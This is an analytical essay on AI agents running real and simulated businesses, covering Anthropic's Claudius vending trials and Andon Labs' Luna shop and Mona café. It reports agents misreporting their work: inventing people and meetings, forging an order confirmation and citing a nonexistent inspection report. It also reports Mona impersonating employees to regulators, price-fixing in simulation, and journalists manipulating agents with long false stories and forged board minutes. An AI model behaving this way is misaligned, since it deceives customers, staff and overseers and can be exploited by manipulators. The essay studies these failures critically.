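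The designers' own rule, which keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use, made $15.8 million. There was no human player. The designers loosely estimate that $2.2 billion is possible, but that is about 140 times what their rule earned, so it is a poor guide to what a competent manager would achieve.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tested made a profit. They take this as a sign that agents are weak even at short-term goals. But the company starts with no customers and its investments pay off slowly, so 50 days may be too short for anyone to make a profit. Removing the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents seem to be better at setting up a business than at continually adjusting it as customers come to expect more.

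### When a simple rule wins

The rules in the four simulations that have one differ in how fair a comparison they offer.

| Simulation | Rule's result | Best model's result | Beaten by the rule | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RetailBench*, easy version | 180 days | 81 days | All 3 models in the framework comparison | No, the rule sees hidden information |
| *MerchantBench* | 24,480 yuan | 59,460 yuan | 6 of 16 combinations of model and framework | Fairly |
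| *AutoVend* | 211,000 yuan | 309,000 yuan | 4 of 5 models | Fairly |
| *CEO-BENCH* | $15.8 million | $12.6 million (best run) | All 16 models | Partly, the rule had many tries |

For the start-up, the researchers tried many versions of the rule in the same simulation and reported the best. Each model had three attempts and had to learn the market as it went. This makes the rule's better result less impressive, but it still shows that steady management would have outperformed the agents.

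*AutoVend* provides the strongest case for the sceptics. Its rule used decades-old methods and no inside information, yet it beat four modern models. The result is less discouraging for a shop owner, who can buy software that uses such a rule and let the agent deal with suppliers and customers. *AutoVend* didn't test an agent that could use the rule as a tool. Such an agent would probably do better than most of the models did alone, provided it didn't override the rule when the rule was working.

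GPT-6.1 Sol's clear win also suggests that the best models are starting to outperform competent routine management. Judging by profit per dollar of computing, a run cost roughly $240 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $3 with DeepSeek, but Sol earned about 175,000 yuan more, so the extra cost was worth it.

### Which weaknesses persist

Early bankruptcy seems to be getting rarer. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each went bankrupt in two of five runs, while their successors GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had no bankruptcies in 15 runs. This matches the improvement on the vending machine. But in *CEO-BENCH*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in two of three runs, while Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt but never made money either. A stronger model that invests boldly can be riskier than a weaker one that does very little.

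Models' tendency to become less active over time is harder to fix. In *MerchantBench*, models missed chances to act, and in *CEO-BENCH*, Opus 4.8 became passive after it had built up some cash. But GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct used over 99% of its chances to act even in its least active month, so the decline isn't inevitable. A scaffold could help by requiring a weekly review of every product, though this would be of little use if the model always decided to change nothing.

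Agents also repeatedly fail to learn from their mistakes, and better models have helped less with this problem. They repeated impossible deliveries in *AutoVend* and bought again from fraudulent suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench*. Agents in the latter simulation used their notes for only 2% of their actions, which may partly explain the failure. Fan and colleagues found that growth slowed after the first quarter of the year but did not collapse near the end, so not all agents got steadily worse.

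The studies disagree most about scaffolds. The Hermes scaffold helped seven of eight models in *MerchantBench*, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in *CEO-BENCH* with the programming tools Claude Code and Codex than with a minimal scaffold. The agents took fewer steps per simulated day with the programming tools. The minimal scaffold also cleared the agent's history every week, keeping only its instructions and a file of notes. This may have stopped old mistakes from influencing new decisions, as in the experiments on long runs. Adding more software around a model therefore doesn't always improve results, and programming tools may be poorly suited to management.

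Model rankings also differ between the studies. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes came first in *MerchantBench*, but Qwen3.7-Max came 13th of 18 in *E-Commerce Bench*.

### How simulated customers affect the scores

Real sales data makes a simulation more believable, but it rarely settles how customers would react to a price that the shop never charged. *AutoVend* checked its demand model against eight weeks of sales from 67 real machines and got the total right to within 0.7%. It acknowledges that it didn't check the effect of prices but assumed that customers react strongly, with price elasticities between 2.4 and 3.5.

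That assumption can turn a good decision into a bad one. Suppose a snack costs the shop 5 yuan and sells for 10. Raising the price to 11 increases the profit on each sale by 20%. With an elasticity of 3, sales fall by about 25% and total profit falls by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales fall by only 13% and total profit rises by 4%. GPT-6.1 Sol's prices supposedly cost it 30 yuan per machine per day, or about 109,000 yuan over the run. That loss could be smaller if real customers cared less about price.

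A simulation can also penalise a belief that would be reasonable elsewhere. Opus 4.8 was wrong to think removing weak products would help the rest, because each product in *MerchantBench* attracts its own customers. On a real shopping site, where products from the same shop may compete for attention, a smaller range might have helped a bit, but not enough to justify cutting it from 47 products to three.

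Simulated suppliers are more likely to make an agent look better than it is. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play them, because it may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. *E-Commerce Bench* avoids this by setting prices by fixed rules and using a language model only to word the messages. But its fraudulent suppliers do fairly limited harm. They overcharge within the range of honest prices or deliver most of what they owe, rather than taking the money and delivering nothing, which helps explain how Sol could lose so much to them and still come first.

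Final scores also depend on which assets each benchmark counts. *AutoVend* counts unexpired stock at what the agent paid for it, so Kimi K3's warehouse full of unwanted goods still counted as wealth. *CEO-BENCH* counts only cash. GPT-5.6 Sol still got the second-highest score even though it had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, while Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week. For an owner who wanted to keep the company, the difference between those two runs would be much bigger than the $1.3 million between their scores.

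## Real vending shops in offices, 2025

In the spring of 2025, Andon Labs took the program behind its simulated vending machine, removed the simulated customers and put the agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The founders recall in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, that the first version took about three days to build. They expected the agent to notice which snacks sold and order more of them. But customers could write to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and most of the activity came from people who requested strange products and haggled over the price.

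Andon Labs then ran similar shops in other offices, with different models and different human checks on spending.

| Shop | Model | Human check on purchases | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Andon Labs received every order | Loss |
| Seven machines at AI and related companies, to August 2025 | Six different models | Andon Labs made the final purchase | No meaningful profit |
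| Anthropic, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | The agent had to ask a human before buying | Weekly profits from October |
| Wall Street Journal, late 2025, first version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A reporter approved purchases | More than $1,000 in the red |
| Wall Street Journal, late 2025, second version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None for orders up to $80 | Bankrupt |

### A month at Anthropic

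The first shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Under its instructions, the agent, Claudius, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could pay Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock and inspect the shop. Anthropic did not tell the agent that these staff also played the wholesalers, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails. The trial is therefore much better evidence about how an agent treats customers than about how it handles suppliers.

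Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. After an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it set up a service for them. It also refused sensitive orders. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article about Anthropic, that Claudius declined to stock broadswords.

Claudius was much worse at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and it kept the price after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, adding 45 cents to a citrus fruit. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up.

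Claudius's most expensive mistake was selling metal cubes at a loss. An employee had asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and soon many of the staff wanted one. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and quoted prices without checking what they cost. According to Lewis-Kraus, these sales cut the shop's net worth by 17% on one day in April.

Claudius also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and let others use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. A shop offering that discount has to price its goods a third above cost to break even. Claudius replied that the employee had made an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

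This last failure worries me more as a sign that Claudius could not stick to a decision than as a pricing error. A human owner who had worked out that a discount was ruinous would probably remember it the following week. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of the trial, though Claudius may instead have remembered the plan and given in when the next customer asked.

The agents that ran real shops were bad at budgeting too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview, Petersson describes an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each when it had about $1,600. After the payment failed, it bought three, which left it with $100.

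Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. It also thought that better instructions, better tools and more capable models could fix many of the failures, and that AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon.

### The agent that claimed to be a person

One of Claudius's failures had little to do with trade. On 31 March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

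The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes from that day describe a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to its puzzled customers and resumed selling snacks.

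Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, suspects that his writing style contributed. Claudius wrote him formal business messages, and when he answered very briefly, it complained that he was unprofessional. According to Petersson, Claudius's belief that it was human then spread from this exchange to its simultaneous conversations with customers. The episode lasted more than 36 hours.

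The episode resembles the breakdowns in the original Vending-Bench, where agents treated a wrong first explanation as a fact and built on it. Claudius also recovered by luck, because it replaced one false story with another that happened to lead it back to normal behavior. An owner couldn't count on that, and wouldn't want a record of an imaginary meeting in the shop's notes.

### Seven machines and a happy hour

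By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines and tried six models in them. More than 500 people had used the machines, spending over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team". None of them met the standard of three months without a rescue.

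One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders. When a customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, the agent added one to the order for $1. By its own estimate, the goods it sold would cost about $493,000 to supply, and it had taken $40. One customer talked the agent into selling him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. If Andon Labs had honoured the deal, this customer would have cost it more than three times the total sales of all seven machines.

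The rescue took little effort. Someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, and the agent worked out that it was close to insolvency, wrote to Andon Labs for advice, and then cancelled the orders. Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track, whether the reminder came from staff or from a well-meaning customer.

This is encouraging because the agent could judge the deal once it considered the question. The developers could use software to prompt the agent with the question before every sale. Andon Labs already sent its agents a daily message prompting them to reflect on their goals, but customers could order cars for a dollar between messages.

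Agents also invented things to satisfy the person they were talking to. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and when a founder doubted this, it supplied the program's name and technical details. Another, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, made up a four-person pricing team and named all four members, after writing in its reasoning that it had no names to give. The same model linked to a monthly safety inspection report that didn't exist and summarized its findings. In the August interview, Backlund described an agent that claimed to have placed an order and, when he asked for proof, emailed itself a forged confirmation and forwarded it to him.

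Andon Labs is cautious about calling all of this deception, since an agent may have lost the correct information. But a shop that shows an inspector an invented inspection report is in serious trouble whatever the agent intended.

The failures were partly due to the scaffold. Slack passed only users' names to the agents, so people created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No one received a laptop, because a human still had to complete the purchase. The developers could easily fix how the agents identify users, but it is less clear why the agent accepted such a low price.

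### A second phase with a manager

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Besides the customer records, visible purchase costs and price checks, it now had a web browser, a tool for setting reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. Andon Labs also split the agent into several branches, so each conversation with a customer had its own context and the branches shared only some memory. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

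The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. Clothius, a separate agent for branded goods, sold stress balls at a margin of over 40% but lost about 50% on hats.

Anthropic says only that weeks at a loss were "largely eliminated", and concedes that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. It also doesn't mention the cost of running the models, which at Andon Market, the San Francisco boutique, is far higher than revenue. The chart is good evidence that Claudius had stopped selling most things below cost, but weaker evidence that the shop would have made money after all its expenses.

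The most noticeable addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as Claudius's manager. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and financial decisions needed its approval. After it was added, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items.

But the manager was not strict. It refused more than 100 requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these can cost more than the discounts they replace. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and, in one month, gives 100 discounts of 20% and ten full refunds. It forgoes $200 on the discounts and $100 on the refunds. If it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds the next month, it forgoes $40 and $300, which is $40 more in total.

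The manager also made mistakes. In one message to Claudius, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low. On some nights the two agents kept writing to each other for hours, in capital letters, about "eternal transcendence".

Backlund told Latent Space how the manager gradually became less strict. It would insist on the profit margin, Claudius would reply that this particular customer was in a difficult situation, and the manager would agree to an exception. Petersson hypothesizes that both agents had been trained to be helpful assistants, and that they drifted back to that behavior when hours of talking to each other filled the context with their own messages.

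Another cause may be that both agents were the same model, and Anthropic points out that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots. The manager also seems to have got its information about each case mostly from Claudius, which already leaned toward approving the request. A human manager who relied on a lenient clerk's account of every customer might also approve a lot of refunds.

### Why Anthropic credits the procedures

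Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its manager, and lists the required checks among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. With the checks, it had to look up both before answering. Its prices were higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic.

This account is plausible because the procedure addresses a known cause of losses. An agent that checks the cost of a tungsten cube before quoting a price is much less likely to sell it at a loss. The manager's effect is harder to trace because the manager reduced one kind of generosity but increased two others.

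Even so, the trial can't show how much the procedures contributed, because the model changed twice and the tools, instructions, products and locations also changed. Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine, which made it easier to profit from the cubes that had lost the shop so much money in the spring. Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic acknowledges that it adjusted the system throughout and that there is no clear boundary between the two phases.

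With four machines, Anthropic could have separated some of these causes. It could have required price checks at two machines for a month, left the other two without, and then swapped them. Four machines are few, but swapping would have partly controlled for differences between sites, since customers in New York may differ from those in London. Anthropic could also, with little effort, have given the old model, Sonnet 3.7, the new tools and had it answer the customer requests that had gone wrong in the spring. If it had quoted sensible prices with a price check, the improvement would have come mostly from the scaffold.

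### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

Anthropic's staff had lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company looked for new people to try. In late 2025 it gave the Wall Street Journal both versions of the system, one after the other. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, describes the trial in the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached, with no locks or sensors. Stern unpacked deliveries, filled the shelves and logged the stock, and people paid on trust at a touch screen. Claudius started with $1,000.

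The first version of Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7. When only a few colleagues were in the chat, it refused to order a PlayStation 5 or sell cigarettes. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking this rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

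By then the shop had lost more than $1,000. The article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, presumably because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

Stern had to approve purchases in this version, so she must have let the PlayStation through as part of an experiment in what the agent would do. Human approval protects a shop only if the person approving wants it to survive. An owner would surely have stopped the order, but then a human would have been rescuing the shop from the agent's mistake.

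After a week, Andon Labs installed the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the AI manager. This version ended the giveaway and for a while rejected requests for lower prices and special items. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet machine returned with a forged company document and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's authority and stopped all sales for profit.

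At first the agents handled this well. Claudius told the manager that the minutes looked fabricated and were probably an attempt at fraud. The manager demanded confirmation from one of the supposed board members and told Claudius not to obey until the confirmation arrived. But the two agents kept discussing it, and eventually the manager accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

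This seems to me the most informative failure of the year, because the agents had the right answer and then abandoned it. They had no way to enforce their own decision, so being better at recognising forgeries would not have helped. A model can be talked out of a procedure that it has only been instructed to follow. If the checkout software had refused any price below cost without the owner's consent, no number of messages would have changed that. A rule like that would also have blocked the dollar Cybertruck and the cheap tungsten cubes. Since the developers could install it before a trial began, it wouldn't count as a rescue.

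Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to the newspaper that the agent's context window had filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and rules. That fits what Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution in August, when he said that agents usually resisted a trick that took one or two messages but always ended up believing a story that someone built up over ten or more. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, added that the model in the machine had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic sells.

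### Does training for helpfulness make a poor trader?

Anthropic's main explanation for these failures is that developers train models to be helpful. An assistant should usually do what the user asks, but a shopkeeper has to turn down many requests. Anthropic speculated about this after the first phase, and after the second it suspected that many of the problems came from the models making decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Petersson says Andon Labs wanted an entrepreneur, which might stock an item once five other people had asked for it. Claudius behaved like an assistant and went to find the item.

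The direction of Claudius's errors supports this. They mostly favoured the customer, whereas an agent that was merely bad at arithmetic would overcharge about as often as it undercharged. Claudius also told people what they wanted to hear when it invented a shopping tool and forged an order confirmation.

However, customers have no reason to argue for higher prices, so an agent that was easily confused by persistent arguments would also lose money mainly through discounts, even if it had no wish to please anyone. When Claudius refused the Irn-Bru offer, the customer's interest and the shop's were the same. Either a helpful assistant or a greedy trader would have ordered the drink immediately, so at least some of Claudius's trouble was bad judgement.

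Helpfulness doesn't explain the forged board minutes very well either. A ruthless manager that believed in the board would still have had to obey it. The agents needed to stay suspicious, which is different from being stingy.

Petersson's further explanation is that models fail to apply information they have. A model will correctly identify an act as illegal when asked directly, he says, but not when a customer leads it towards the act step by step. The agents' enthusiastic response to an illegal contract to buy onions could be an example. This problem would affect a hard-nosed agent as much as a kind one.

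The excessive generosity does not seem to be permanent. By 2026, Backlund found that Claudius, running on a newer Sonnet model, was better at not quoting prices that were too low. In simulation, some Claude models have gone to the other extreme and withheld refunds or engaged in price-fixing. Andon Labs also found that models in its simulation become more or less aggressive depending on how strongly their instructions stress profit.

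A model that drives a hard bargain with suppliers by email could still give a PlayStation to a persuasive journalist. The simulation doesn't test for this, because no colleague in it spends an afternoon and 140 messages on a story about the Soviet Union. Its results therefore don't establish that developers have stopped models from being too easily persuaded and now have the opposite problem.

### Staff and reporters as customers

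All these trials may be unrepresentative, because people who work at an AI company or are writing an article about an AI are unusually keen to break it. Andon Labs' founders disagree about how much this matters. Petersson thinks the machines at AI laboratories are probably less realistic than the simulation. He argues that customers would behave much more like the simulated ones if nobody knew that an AI ran the vending machine. Backlund replies that people will try to mess with any AI agent they can chat with.

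Both are probably right about different shops. A machine that only takes payment gives a cheat few opportunities. But a shop that answers messages, takes special orders and decides on refunds has to talk to people, and word would spread if it were easy to fool. If only one customer in a thousand is a determined cheat, a shop with 40 customers a day would still meet one about every 25 days, or three or four in the three months it has to run without a rescue. The harm would depend on how much each one could get.

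The objection overlooks that the office customers also made the job easier. One employee knew about the onion law, and another told Claudius that its offer to a security guard was below the minimum wage. During the happy hour, a customer's warning helped the agent recognize that it was about to go bankrupt. Strangers would have less reason to protect a street shop's finances. The office customers were therefore both unusually hostile and unusually helpful, and the trials don't show which effect was larger.

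Anthropic's results are harder to interpret because Claudius became steadily profitable at about the time its customers got bored with bargaining. In the same season, people in a newsroom who were new to trying to exploit a similar system made it fail within weeks. This suggests that by late 2025 Claudius could trade profitably with well-meaning customers, but not with those determined to take advantage of it. Anthropic says much the same, and adds that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

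Andon Labs' founders have since sounded more confident. In June 2026, Petersson told Lichtenberg that six months after the start, the Anthropic machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". A host of the Latent Space podcast said it was now profitable, and the founders did not object. Both claims may well be true, but neither came with a profit figure or a count of how often staff had stepped in.

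The agents' teamwork had improved by then but was still imperfect. The manager now handled new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests, and both could buy goods on Amazon through a browser. Backlund recalled a recent case in which the manager told Claudius not to make a purchase because the manager would place the order itself. Claudius had already started the checkout, didn't read the message in time, and reported that it had just placed the order. The manager replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored instructions.

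## A street shop and a café with human staff, 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses that, unlike an office vending shop, pay rent, employ staff and serve the public. Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, is run by an agent called Luna, and Andon Café in Stockholm is run by one called Mona. Both agents have to manage people, which the office agents hardly did, and have bills to pay even in weeks with no sales.

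### Luna's tools and limits

Andon Labs did much of the work before Luna started. It signed the three-year lease and obtained the permits, according to an April Bloomberg report carried by Accounting Today as *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The team also opened Luna's bank and email accounts and told it to begin by hiring someone to run the shop day to day, deciding what to sell and ordering the stock, according to NBC News. Luna started with $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit.

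Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It monitors the shop through security cameras and talks to the staff on Slack. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna lists the commercial software it uses, including Square for the checkout kiosk and Gusto for personnel. A second agent, Wren, handles the phone. The system can receive calls but not make them, yet it promised to call the interviewer back. Luna attributed this mistake to the way it had briefed Wren.

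Customers have to call Luna to complete a purchase. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that this isn't technically necessary, but Andon Labs wants people to experience checking out with an AI. A clerk told the newsletter that customers' most consistent behavior is haggling with Luna and asking for discounts. This supports Backlund's view that even people who don't work at an AI company will try to get a better deal from any agent they can talk to.

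Luna seems to price better than the office agent did. It told Sherwood News that it had paid $162 for tungsten cubes, which had lost Claudius money, and was selling them for $225, a margin of 28%. It was aiming for a margin in the mid-30s across the whole shop. These are the agent's own figures from the first weeks, and it had only just put the cubes on sale.

Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accounts from August disagree about which model it was using. Stan gives Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) and TechFeed give Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 seems more likely, since an article could easily repeat the launch model by mistake. By December the name on the counter was Fable 5.2, so the shop has probably had at least three models in eight months.

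### Hiring, rotas and candles

Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. The clerk who spoke to Sources said her interview went smoothly, but she found it jarring that Luna revealed it was an AI only towards the end. Felix Johnson, who became the store lead, told Bloomberg that he had talked himself into "a pretty good pay", raising an offer of $21 an hour to $24.

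The rota went wrong almost at once. According to SFist, Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening. According to Bloomberg, Luna decided on a whim not to staff a busy weekend period as planned, then changed its mind after discussing it with the team. These may be two versions of one incident. A reminder would prevent the first kind of mistake but not the second, in which the shift was already planned and Luna misjudged its importance. When Luna cancels a shift unexpectedly, Andon Labs' staff have to work out how to pay the person due to work it.

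The stock puzzled visitors. A New York Times reporter quoted by the Retail Owners Institute found empty front windows, no signs on the façade, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. By August, The Hustle had also reported misprinted mugs, $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art and 1,000 toilet seat covers, which Luna had listed as merchandise.

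The Hustle reported that Luna often reordered products that weren't selling, as Kimi K3 did with its simulated warehouse. This is a more serious problem than odd taste, which is forgivable in a boutique. Luna told Sherwood News that it had kept reordering bottled water until Leah Stamm, who handles the shop's finances at Andon Labs, asked it to consider whether the shop needed any. Luna then cancelled the recurring order and offered free tap water. It presented this as a lesson in questioning assumptions, which it may have been, but it also counts as a rescue, though one that took little effort, because a human noticed the problem and prompted the correction.

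Luna also overestimated how soon the shop could make a profit. In April it predicted that a profit was possible within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After four months the shop still hadn't made one.

### The worker who was late for 17 shifts

Six days before hiring its first staff, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that the worker was alone on one of these shifts and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

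*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems besides lateness. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the worker announced a second trip to the store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Luna took no steps to dismiss the worker until people at Andon Labs asked it to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and consider whether the worker was a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, it first recommended a formal warning. A member of Andon Labs' staff also told it that the worker had already received warnings, and after more prompting it agreed to the dismissal. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought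 a person should deliver the news in conversation.

Luna first recommended a warning, which was what the handbook called for if the worker had never received a formal one. It is unclear whether the worker had. Stan reports that Luna had spent months issuing progressively stronger warnings and arranging extra training. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a second-hand summary of Andon Labs' research on its two shops, counts 27 late arrivals and no warnings. If the blog is right, the dismissal skipped a step in Luna's own policy because of something a human had told Luna.

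Andon Labs called this the first known case of an AI boss firing a human, and acknowledged that Luna had needed a reminder. The case is weak evidence of independent management, because getting the agent to look up its policy was one rescue and pressing it past its first answer was arguably another. Petersson said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". Most managers probably would have, since a shop that stays shut for an hour loses sales and the trust of customers who find the door locked.

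The company also replayed the case with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and weaker ones hesitated more. This suggests that newer models will manage staff more firmly, but it doesn't address the main failure, which was that for weeks nothing prompted Luna to check the late arrivals against the handbook. A model that gives the right answer when given both might still not look for them during a busy week.

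Software could close much of that gap. A program could compare the rota with each worker's arrival times and send Luna the relevant handbook rule after the third late arrival. But this would only work for rules that someone had thought to automate. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs' diagnosis is that current agents follow direct instructions but are poor at remembering things for long and at acting without being prompted.

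After dismissing a worker with a record of lateness, Luna rushed to find a replacement. It recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment, which suggested the candidate might also be unreliable.

### Kind bosses

According to LobsterBlog, Luna and Mona also approved every request for time off, including seven with less than 48 hours' notice that left the store closed. Luna offered to lend an employee money through Venmo although it had no account, a year after Claudius had invented a Venmo account.

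One employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed. Luna said of the decision, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." LobsterBlog reports that the arrangement broke California labour law, but The Hustle writes only that Luna nearly broke such laws, so someone may have stopped it in time.

Luna answers legal questions well when someone asks them directly. Sherwood News gave it a hypothetical choice between two equal candidates, one of them pregnant, and it replied that considering the pregnancy would violate state and federal law. It also said it wouldn't retaliate against staff who formed a union. The worker who asked to work all of May had a sympathetic reason, and the request didn't look like a legal question. Petersson had noticed the same pattern in the office agents.

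Changing the model would change how lenient the AI boss is. In Andon Labs' test scenarios, where the interests of staff and business conflict, GLM 5.2 favored the employee 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol favored the business 74% of the time, LobsterBlog reports. Petersson is uneasy about using a model that favors the business, though an owner might prefer one. He told Inc., in an article carried by The Star, that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The price-fixing in the simulated vending contests gives him some reason to worry.

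### Who makes the decisions?

Petersson says the businesses have zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs goes further in its Y Combinator profile, calling safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Luna wrote in April that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input.

But humans had considerable power over the shop. The founders told NBC News that they still approved significant purchases. Luna told Sherwood News that Stamm approved some financial matters, and that changes to opening hours, large investments and new policies needed sign-off from what it calls its board, a few people at Andon Labs. SFGate also reported in September that people rubber-stamped Luna's decisions. One employee described Luna to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had. The clerk who spoke to *IEEE Spectrum* similarly said that he was almost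 running the store himself.

Petersson's claim that no human sets the prices and SFGate's claim that humans have the last word could both be fair. Luna probably starts most decisions, Andon Labs can block the large ones, and the clerks deal with whatever Luna can't detect or misses.

Measuring Luna's reliability requires knowing how often people refuse or change its requests, and that figure is missing. Suppose Luna sends two decisions a day for approval. People would intervene less than once a month if they changed one decision in a hundred, and six times a month if they changed one in ten. A log of refused and altered requests would show the actual rate, and Andon Labs presumably has most of the records needed to make one.

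Some interventions pushed Luna to act more independently. Early on, it deferred too much, and Stamm told it to do the analysis and make the decision itself. A good board might say the same to a new human manager, so this is closer to advice than to rescue. Luna's early deference is also consistent with the passivity of many agents in the simulations.

Credit for the shop's successes is also hard to assign. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in a post that it had built relationships with local artists and secured deals to sell their work on consignment. But Bloomberg credits Johnson with helping to start the programme that lets local artists display their paintings, "with Luna's blessing". Both may have contributed. In the same post, Luna conceded that people are far better than it expected at serving customers in person, and that the staff create a warmth it can't reproduce through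 a kiosk screen.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

A café is harder to run than a gift shop in one respect, because much of the stock goes bad within days. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and started with a little over $21,000. *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report from May (Brooks, 2026), describes Mona's brief instructions, which were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details and ask for new tools when necessary.

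Mona handled the paperwork surprisingly well. It arranged contracts for electricity and internet, secured permits for serving food and for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, and Fortune reports that Mona also screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. This was probably the strongest performance in either trial, given that the business was new and the city has strict rules.

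Mona applied for the seating permit through a police website that didn't require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for official business. It included its own sketch of the street outside, which it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. A human café owner who did that could be in real trouble, and even if the permits were in order, impersonating employees fails the requirement that a reliable shopkeeper be honest.

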